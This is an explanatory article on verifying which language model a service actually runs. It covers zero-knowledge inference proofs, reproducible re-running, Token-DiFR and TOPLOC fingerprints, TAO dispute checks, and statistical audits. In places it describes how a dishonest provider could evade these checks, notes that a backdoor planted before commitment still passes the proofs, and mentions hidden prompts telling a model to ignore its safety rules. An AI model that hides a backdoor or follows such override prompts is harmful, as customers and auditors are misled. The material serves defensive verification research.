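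A dishonest provider could commit to a model that costs less to run than the one it advertises, and correctly prove that this model produced every answer. Customers therefore need to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. For an open model in Solberg's system, anyone can download the weights and recompute the root. For secret weights, whoever tested the model would have to confirm that the commitment belongs to it. Knowing the model's advertised size is not enough. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but fills parts of it with zeros or simple patterns. The model then takes far less computation to run, but the proofs are still valid.

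### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication, and there is a quick way to check a product without recomputing it. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C for these matrices:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 2  0 |     C = |  4  10 |
    | 3  4 |         | 1  5 |         | 10  20 |
```

The checker picks a random vector, say r = (3, 7), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br = (6, 38), so A(Br) = (6 + 76, 18 + 152) = (82, 170), and Cr = (12 + 70, 30 + 140) = (82, 170). The two agree, so the checker accepts. If the provider had given 21 instead of 20 in the bottom right corner of C, the second entry of Cr would have been 177, and the checker would have rejected the claim.

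If each entry of r is equally likely to be any of N values, a false C passes with probability at most 1/N. The check takes less computation because it never multiplies two matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

The provider must not know r before it has fixed C. If it knew that r would be (3, 7), it could replace the second row of C with (17, 17), which is wrong but still gives 17 × 3 + 17 × 7 = 170. In a live exchange, the checker waits for C before choosing r. For a proof that anyone can check later, designers use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the provider computes r by hashing everything it has already committed to. Changing C then changes r unpredictably. The provider can still try many false versions of C in search of one that passes the check, so each attempt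 must have an extremely small chance of success.

This check requires the customer to have A, B and C, so it doesn't work if B contains secret weights. Many proof systems instead use the sumcheck protocol, published in 1992. They encode each matrix as a polynomial and test claims about it at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, just as two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false claim about a whole matrix almost certainly becomes a false claim about the polynomial's value at a random point. Solberg's system reduces a claim about the last layer to a claim about that layer's inputs and weights. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the system repeats this step until it reaches the prompt. The customer knows the prompt and can check that claim directly, while the provider proves that the claimed values for the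 weights agree with the commitment.

Besides multiplication, a language model applies nonlinear functions, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. These need different treatment. Solberg's integer model replaces them with lookup tables, and the prover shows that every pair of input and output appears in the right table.

Many proof systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, which gives a provider another way to cheat. If an intermediate sum could exceed the prime, the provider could substitute another integer with the same remainder. With the prime 7, for example, 10 and 3 are indistinguishable because both leave a remainder of 3. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because computers handle numbers of that size quickly. To prevent substitution, it proves a bound for every step that keeps the numbers below the prime.

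### What zero knowledge adds

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a small example of a zero-knowledge proof. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the sum, 5, with a proof that it ran correctly. Someone who checks the proof can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or 6 and 4,294,967,295. The last pair works because the program keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the sum, so the result wraps around to 5. In a similar proof for a language model, the weights correspond to the secret numbers and the model's answer to the published sum.

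Such a system needs three properties, which Succinct, a company that builds proof software, lists for each of its protocols. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts whenever the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with very low probability, whatever the prover does. Solberg calculates this probability for *Sable* as 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, taking into account a puzzle added to slow down repeated attempts.

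*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The formal definition requires a simulator, a procedure that produces transcripts indistinguishable from real ones without using the secret. A real transcript therefore can't reveal anything about the secret. The simulator doesn't undermine soundness because, unlike a real prover, it can choose the random challenges in advance. The false row (17, 17) passed the matrix check in the same way.

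*Sable* is sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few values computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. He therefore recommends it for auditing open models, whose weights are already public.

### FlashProve

FlashProve is the largest test of zero-knowledge inference with published code. Anthropic released it on 2 November 2026, after publicly committing to a prototype of this kind, as *AViD Workshop 2026* had noted. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 to 17 billion of them for any one token, because a router picks a few experts each time. They started from a third party's 4-bit version and converted it to integer arithmetic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources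 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these costs:

| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores |
| Data sent to the customer | 6.5 MB commitment, plus 18.78 MB per 1,024-token request |
| Checking one proof | about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
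| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | about 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The proving speed counts every token in the text, most of which the customer may have supplied. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles texts of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and by default each proof checks only one generated token, the one that follows the text. At 110 tokens per second, it takes nearly four minutes to verify 24 new tokens. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but it then uses a looser test. Ticong reports no measurable loss of speed when it does this.

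The 72-fold and 94-fold figures compare proving with prompt processing in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100 GPUs. Writing a reply takes longer per token than processing a prompt, because a GPU processes prompt tokens together but writes reply tokens one at a time. The ratio would probably be lower for a request with a long reply.

The provider has to renew the commitment because each batch of proofs uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A service with a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days, and a trusted party would have to confirm each time that the new commitment matches the certified model.

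Earlier systems were much slower. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site citing Anthropic's technical report, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code.

Infobae also lists several limitations from the report. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture. It does not protect against someone measuring how long each proof takes to generate, which might reveal something about the weights. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

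FlashProve's team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. *ArkLib*, which introduces a Lean library for this kind of work, notes that the security proofs of such systems are long and intricate, and that a single soundness bug can let a prover convince the verifier of something false. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that provably accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with it on every test proof but has no such guarantee. According to Song, the proof of zero knowledge covers single requests and not yet batches, although FlashProve's speed measurements used batches.

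The program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there could prevent an honest provider from producing a valid proof or leak the weights, but it couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false answer. A reader also has to check that the Lean theorems mean what the paper describes, because Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

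### Why honest answers fail the exact check

The FlashProve team also compared the integer model with 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point inference. No reply matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. Ticong notes that the team scored these replies without generating full proofs, and that the mismatches don't show that anyone substituted a model.

The result is unsurprising, because floating-point results vary with the hardware and the order of operations, and the integer model also rounds differently throughout. Solberg reports that the integer model's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply would match everywhere with probability 0.932^100, or about 0.0009, so one would expect no matches among 192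 replies. This is only a rough guide, because mismatches aren't independent and a model's own replies may be easier to predict than Wikipedia.

An honest provider running an ordinary floating-point service would therefore fail the exact check almost every time. Song adds that failures can leak secrets, because whether a proof succeeds depends on values inside the model. A customer who sends enough prompts and records which ones get proofs could learn something about those values.

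The provider could solve this by serving the integer model itself. Solberg built software to do so for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. The integer model generated single replies about 30% faster than the 16-bit version because it has fewer bytes of weights to read. When handling 32 requests at once, however, it ran at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also 8.3% higher.

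The integer model can also behave differently in ways that an average score doesn't show. When Solberg gave 1,319 school-level maths problems to another model, Qwen3-32B, the integer version scored only 1.7 percentage points lower than the 16-bit version. But it began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. A certifier would need to test the integer model separately, because the proof does not cover the floating-point model it came from. FlashProve did not test its integer model on any task benchmark.

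The alternative is to allow some deviation from the integer model's preferred tokens. FlashProve's optional policy does this, but as Ticong explains, it doesn't establish how the text was generated. A reply from a cheaper model would pass if every token scored well enough under the committed model. Stricter limits would catch more substitutes but also reject more genuine replies. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use. Solberg's system does, by deriving the seed from a number that the customer supplies. It also proves that the model stopped where it should, whereas in FlashProve a truncated reply still passes verification.

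### Earlier systems and cheaper ones

The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM was among the first systems to prove inference for models with billions of weights while keeping the weights secret. Song reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one inference for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on an A100 GPU. Per weight and token, *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because zkLLM uses much larger prime numbers and also provides zero knowledge. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extended such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, but the software ran only on CPUs and was still very slow.

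*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving language-model inference from end to end. The description accompanying its code, also titled *DeepProve*, lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. The proof covers every layer, from the first encoding of the prompt to the choice of the highest-scoring next token, whereas some other schemes skip layers to gain speed.

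Proving only a random sample of the model's computation takes less work than proving all of it. In SLP, a 2026 scheme that Song describes, the provider first commits to the values passed between all the blocks of a model, then proves a few randomly chosen blocks. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, proving 5 of 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds. Three of the five were chosen at random from the internal blocks, so a provider that falsified a single internal block would be caught only about 2% of the time.

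Falsifying half the blocks is riskier, but the provider would still go undetected about one time in eight. If the provider derived the random choice from its own commitment, it could keep trying commitments until the choice suited it, which according to Song takes only 12.5 milliseconds. SLP therefore needs random numbers from an outside source. The prototype is also not zero-knowledge.

Song's own system, which is independent of Anthropic's despite its name, also samples the computation but lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point software. For each sampled operation, the prover shows that the output is within a rounding margin of the correct result for the inputs the model actually used. Each operation starts from the recorded inputs, so small differences don't build up across layers as they do when a verifier compares a whole run with an integer model. In tests on five models,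 the check wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million matrix-operation blocks.

The security lost by sampling can be calculated. If at least a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − σ)^k. Song allows for a provider that makes 2^64 attempts and requires the provider's overall chance of success to stay below 2^−40, so each attempt must succeed with probability below 2^−104. For σ = 0.5, 105 samples are enough. The system takes 105 from each of three pools, or 315 in total. If less than a fraction σ of the computation is bad, it may pass every time.

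| Bad computation that may pass | Samples per answer | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

At the default setting, a provider could skip nearly half the computation in every answer, or replace nearly half the tokens. Song argues that common ways of saving money affect much more than that, since routing a request to a smaller model makes almost every operation wrong. But a provider can also ignore the parts of a long text to which the model assigns very little attention, because the error stays within the rounding margin. In tests on a small model, this could save up to 34–55% of the computation for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

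The prototype is also still slow. With a smaller sample and a weaker security target, proving one answer from a 600-million-weight model took about 103 times as long as generating it. The zero-knowledge argument for the newest version is incomplete. To reduce the computation, Song suggests that the provider commit to every answer but prove only a random 1%. A provider that cheats on 300 answers would then go undetected with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but a customer who depends on one particular answer will usually have no proof of it.

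*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification without zero-knowledge proofs, using methods that already let a provider run a model on a prompt while keeping the prompt private. The verification adds only a few extra tokens of computation. It is generally faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but a service that doesn't already use private inference would have to adopt it first.

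### Valid proofs of bad answers

Suppose a company commits to the two-weight classifier from the first section, with weights 2 and −1. An applicant submits (5, 9). The classifier computes 10 − 9 = 1 and approves, although the policy requires a refusal whenever *b* is above 8. The company can still attach a valid proof to this decision, and the verifier will accept it, because the committed classifier does compute 1 from these inputs.

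A backdoor planted before the provider committed to the weights would also pass, and the proof would show that any harmful output it caused came from the certified model. Ticong therefore leaves accuracy, safety and fitness for a particular task to separate evaluations.

A proof also covers only the inputs and tokens in its statement. Song notes that FlashProve and similar full-proof systems don't cover hidden system prompts or hidden reasoning. If a service uses a hidden prompt, the customer needs to know the whole prompt or have a proof system that also commits to the hidden part. That commitment shows only that the provider used the same hidden prompt as before, so someone still has to test how the model behaves with it.

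## Re-running outputs on a trusted copy of the model

Anyone who holds a trusted copy of the certified model can check a provider's answer by running the model again, without special hardware or a cryptographic proof. The verifier feeds this *reference model* the prompt and the provider's answer, then checks whether the model would have chosen each token of the answer. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking is three to five times faster in practice, and *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is up to 100 times faster. The verifier can also check only a small random sample of answers. Checking is difficult because an honest provider's answer often differs from the one the verifier's own machine would generate.

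### Why honest runs disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, so the order of addition affects nearly every value and can change which of two closely matched tokens the model chooses.

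Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order of addition in language models to changes in batch size. It rejects the common explanation that a GPU's cores finish at unpredictable times. Kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, almost always fix their order of addition in advance, and repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times gives the same bits every time. But the fixed order depends on the batch size. A kernel can leave each sum to one core when the batch is large, but when it is small, the kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy, then add the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no customer can see.

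Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, with random sampling switched off. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

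Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. Karvonen and colleagues note that an expert may have limited capacity, so which experts handle a token can depend on the other requests in the batch. This doesn't happen in every such model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested several and found that outputs often changed with the number of neighbouring requests but never with their content.

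### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One solution is to write kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With such *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the same approach.

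How much deterministic inference slows a model depends heavily on the design. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, batch-invariant kernels cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast kernels and pads batches so they always have the same shape, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant inference on three large models. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software stack and uses its own deterministic kernels, adding about 1.8% to response time.

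For a verifier, one difference matters more than batch size. The provider generates the answer one token at a time (*decoding*), while the verifier processes the finished text all at once (*prefill*), and the two may use different kernels. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM produce identical results both ways. They compared the scores for every possible next token, bit for bit, at 384 positions per model. The table shows how many positions matched. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens.

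| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

A mismatch here can be a single bit and may not change the chosen token, but a verifier who requires identical scores would reject an honest provider in most of these cases. Vosti, the team's own software, has a machine-checked proof of determinism, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes. The guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of model, software and hardware, so a verifier with a different GPU can't rely on it.

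Cankaya records the conditions of each run rather than changing the provider's software. The record lists the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the provider divided the model among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. When these conditions were reproduced, repeated runs matched bit for bit in nearly every test. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, whose kernels added numbers in whatever order the GPU cores finished.

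The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of four NVIDIA GPUs (A100, L40, L40S and H100). On the building blocks of a small Qwen3 model, its results matched the real hardware's exactly, including 71 million intermediate values in the attention block. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

Under this scheme rounding errors are useful evidence, because a provider who lies about the hardware, the software or the number of requests in a batch will usually produce errors that don't match those claims. Emulation is slow, but checking only a sample makes up for that, as it does for cryptographic proofs. If a provider falsifies one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. Cankaya's figures suggest that 30 or more server processors could do that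 many checks in a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The scheme was designed for rival states monitoring each other's data centres. A commercial provider would have to start keeping these records, and a customer without them needs a test that tolerates some disagreement.

### Token-DiFR and the shared seed

Random sampling complicates such a test because the model may legitimately choose any of several tokens. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this variation by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. Their method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), then measures how far each claimed token is from the one the verifier would have chosen.

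The details depend on how the provider samples. Many services use the Gumbel-Max method, which starts from the model's raw score for each possible next token, called a logit. The sampler drops the tokens that the top-k and top-p settings exclude. It draws a random number for each remaining token from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the token with the highest total

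z = logit + T × noise

where T is the temperature. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it at that temperature. The seed determines all the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate it. The score for a claimed token is

score = (highest total) − (claimed token's total)

Suppose two tokens have logits 5.0 and 4.6, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9. Their totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider claims the model produced the second token, the score is 0. If it claims the first, the score is 5.5 − 5.1 = 0.4. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks the first token about 60% of the time and the second about 40%, so it would have no reason to object to either.

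Honest providers sometimes score above zero too, but usually not by much. If the second token's noise had been 0.51, the totals would have been 5.10 and 5.11. A rounding difference of 0.02 in one logit could then have led an honest provider to choose the first token, which would have scored only 0.01. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter excludes a claimed token, that token's score would be infinite, so the method caps every score at a fixed maximum.

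The seed also prevents a provider from hiding a model substitution by adjusting the temperature. A simpler test averages how improbable the provider's tokens are under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by serving a 4-bit model and adjusting the temperature until the average matched the expected value. The simpler test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

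### How much disagreement counts as honest

The verifier uses *calibration* to decide how high an average score is too high. It runs the genuine model on trusted hardware and records the scores that normal variation produces, then sets the threshold at a level that batches of tokens from the genuine model rarely exceed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two models with 8 billion weights and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Each model answered 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer, under nine setups. Five setups ran the model as specified, on one H200 GPU (the reference), four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or one H200 with different inference software, from Hugging Face. The other four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of intermediate results, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The team used half of the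 tokens to calibrate the detectors and the other half to test them.

For the two smaller models, an honest provider and the verifier chose the same token about 99% of the time. Agreement on the mixture-of-experts model was about 98% with four GPUs, 97% when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, and 95% with the Hugging Face software. Many tokens are so predictable that almost any setup will choose them, so even the 4-bit versions matched 92% to 93% of the time, and runs with the wrong seed matched 76% to 85%. The verifier therefore needs to check many tokens and measure the size of the gaps as well as count them.

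The next table gives the results for the mixture-of-experts model, the hardest of the three. Each value shows how well the scores separate faulty batches from honest ones when the verifier flags fewer than 1% of honest batches as faulty. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
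| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, comes from the same experiment but sets no limit on the rate of false accusations. A few long answers are enough to detect 4-bit weights, but the small change in temperature goes undetected even after 10,000 tokens. This is mainly because this model's results differ enough between A100 and H200 GPUs that a small fault falls within the range of honest scores. When the provider and the verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault.

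The Hugging Face runs are a harder case because their average score on this model was 0.06, slightly above the 4-bit version's 0.05. Any threshold on the average that accepted them would also accept the 4-bit version, so Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the honest group for their main results. They had a reason, since a customer may care about software that changes the outputs that much. But somebody then has to decide in advance which implementations count as the certified model, and a certificate that identifies only the weights does not specify this.

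Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one simulated bug, the sampler picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time, instead of using the model's probabilities. On the mixture-of-experts model, the bug was not detectable from the average score, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores separated the buggy batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier can compute several such summaries from the same run with little extra computation.

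To use Token-DiFR on ordinary traffic, a verifier needs the weights, the provider's sampling procedure and a way to set the seed. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so customers of open models can already spot-check a provider without a seed. These checks can catch mistakes, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. The team has not tested Token-DiFR with *speculative decoding*, a common way to save time by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one accepts or replaces. The provider would have to record what happened to each drafted token so that the verifier could repeat the choice.

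### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Comparing tokens can't distinguish two models when they choose the same token, but the numbers inside the models, called activations, still differ. In TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because rounding affects them least. The provider then finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends its 128 coefficients, which take up 258 bytes. All the last-layer activations of an 8-billion-weight Llama model would take up about 262,000 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks whether they lie close enough to the polynomial.

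In tests with four models, TOPLOC accepted every answer from the right model and rejected every answer from a wrong one. It also rejected every answer written under an altered system prompt, such as an instruction to praise tacos, and accepted every answer produced as claimed when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the team chose the thresholds after looking at errors from the same experiments. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, and the team expected to tell the two apart reliably only on matching hardware and software.

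Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses activations with a random matrix that the provider and the verifier each generate from a shared seed. The matrix reduces thousands of activations to a handful of numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the provider's numbers are far from the verifier's, the full activations were too. The method distinguished 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly with two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed hundreds, and it sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

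A provider can evade both methods because a fingerprint shows only that the activations match the text. The provider can write the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text once through the certified model, and send the activations from that run. Every fingerprint will be correct, even though the certified model chose none of the tokens. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

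Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a provider saves little, since it still has to run the certified model over the whole text. But by their own estimate, processing a finished text is three to five times cheaper than generating one, so a provider with a very small substitute model could still save more than half of its computing costs. The researchers recommend combining the two methods, using Token-DiFR to check the choice of tokens and the fingerprints to check the computation behind them.

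### Putting limits on rounding error

Thresholds based on average scores reveal little about any single step of the computation. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), presented at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, instead limits how much the results of each operation may differ. The provider publishes a commitment to its input and answer, and anyone with the model can re-run it and raise a dispute within a set period. In a dispute, the provider divides the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose results differ too much. They then divide that part in the same way, and continue until one operation is left. With ten parts per round, a computation of 1,000 operations takes three rounds.

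Both sides now agree on the inputs to that operation, and the rules of floating-point arithmetic limit how wrong an honest result can be. When a machine adds *n* numbers, the error is at most

γ × (sum of the numbers' absolute values), where γ = ku / (1 − ku) and k = n − 1

and *u* is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,097 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so a second formula, which holds with at least 99.93% confidence, replaces γ with roughly 4u√k, or about 0.000015.

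Even the second limit leaves room for cheating. Yao and colleagues searched for tiny changes within the limits that would push a model to a different answer. On Qwen3-8B, 6% to 13% of these attacks succeeded under the strict worst-case limits, and up to 2.4% succeeded under the probabilistic ones. The team therefore also measured the actual differences between four types of GPU, which for language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. With thresholds based on these measurements, no attack succeeded, and 1,000 honest runs of each model raised no false disputes.

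The measured thresholds provide less certainty than the formulas. If a result falls within the theoretical limit but outside the measured one, a committee re-runs the operation and votes, so the outcome depends on most of its members being honest. The experiments also used 32-bit arithmetic, so a 16-bit service would need new measurements of the differences. But the provider can use ordinary GPUs and standard kernels, and the system added 0.3% to response time on Qwen3-8B.

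### Who can hold the trusted copy

Most of these methods suit open models, because anyone can download the weights. The developer of a closed model can use them to look for faults in its own service, but customers then have to trust the developer's report of the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check a closed model themselves. The provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers, along with their hashes, and the customer picks a block and recomputes it inside a trusted execution environment. The customer doesn't need an open copy of the model, but once again has to trust the hardware and its signing keys.

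## Statistical tests that use only a service's answers

A customer who has no signed hardware report, proof or shared random seed can still send the same prompts to the service and to a reference model, then test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. When answers are sampled randomly, a single answer is rarely enough to tell, so the customer has to compare distributions, meaning the probabilities of all possible answers.

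This is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the service's distribution, Q, equals the reference model's distribution, P. The auditor decides in advance how often the test may flag an honest service, usually 5% of the time. The test's *power* is its probability of detecting a difference between Q and P when there is one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and measured the distance between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

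MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two of the service's answers to it, E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. For k, Gao and colleagues recommend the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token, so "the red car" and "the old car" score 2.

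Suppose every answer is one word, "heads" or "tails". The reference model answers "heads" 50% of the time and the service's model 80% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, two service answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

With a limited number of answers, the estimated MMD is almost never zero, even for an honest service. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The auditor pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

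The Hamming kernel counts partial matches between answers. A kernel that counted only identical answers would be useless for long texts, because a small sample may contain no two that are identical. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers to each, the test using the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantised and watermarked versions of five models. When a model had been trained for 42 more steps, the test also detected the change more than half the time.

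A test that compares answers position by position can reject a service over a single missing character, because every later character shifts out of place. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a commercial service in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test rejected it every time. After they restored the space, the test rejected it only 21% of the time.

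### Ranks, log probabilities and fingerprints

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model and scores all 101. The score depends on how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each token stood (the average logarithm of its rank). The service's answer then gets a position among the m reference answers,

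r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 63 reference answers score lower and 4 score the same, r falls somewhere between 0.63 and 0.67. For an honest service, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor collects r for 100 prompts and uses the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted values and evenly spaced ones, to see whether they are spread too unevenly.

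The prompts can be ordinary user requests, so a provider will find it hard to detect an audit. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. Its average power was 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, at 0.86 to 0.90. Against 8-bit versions of two of the models, the test's average power was 0.05, no better than the 5% rate of false alarms.

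Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The values fluctuate, so they average several requests for each token and compute

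S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in the first period − mean in the second|

A permutation test then decides whether S is too large. The evaluation covered 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, some altered by as little as one training step. The chance that an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with about $146 for the MMD test.

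This method compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so the auditor needs no copy of the model. It can't show that the service had the certified model at the start, and it doesn't distinguish a change of model from a change of GPU. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints (each one provider's offer of a model) they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities.

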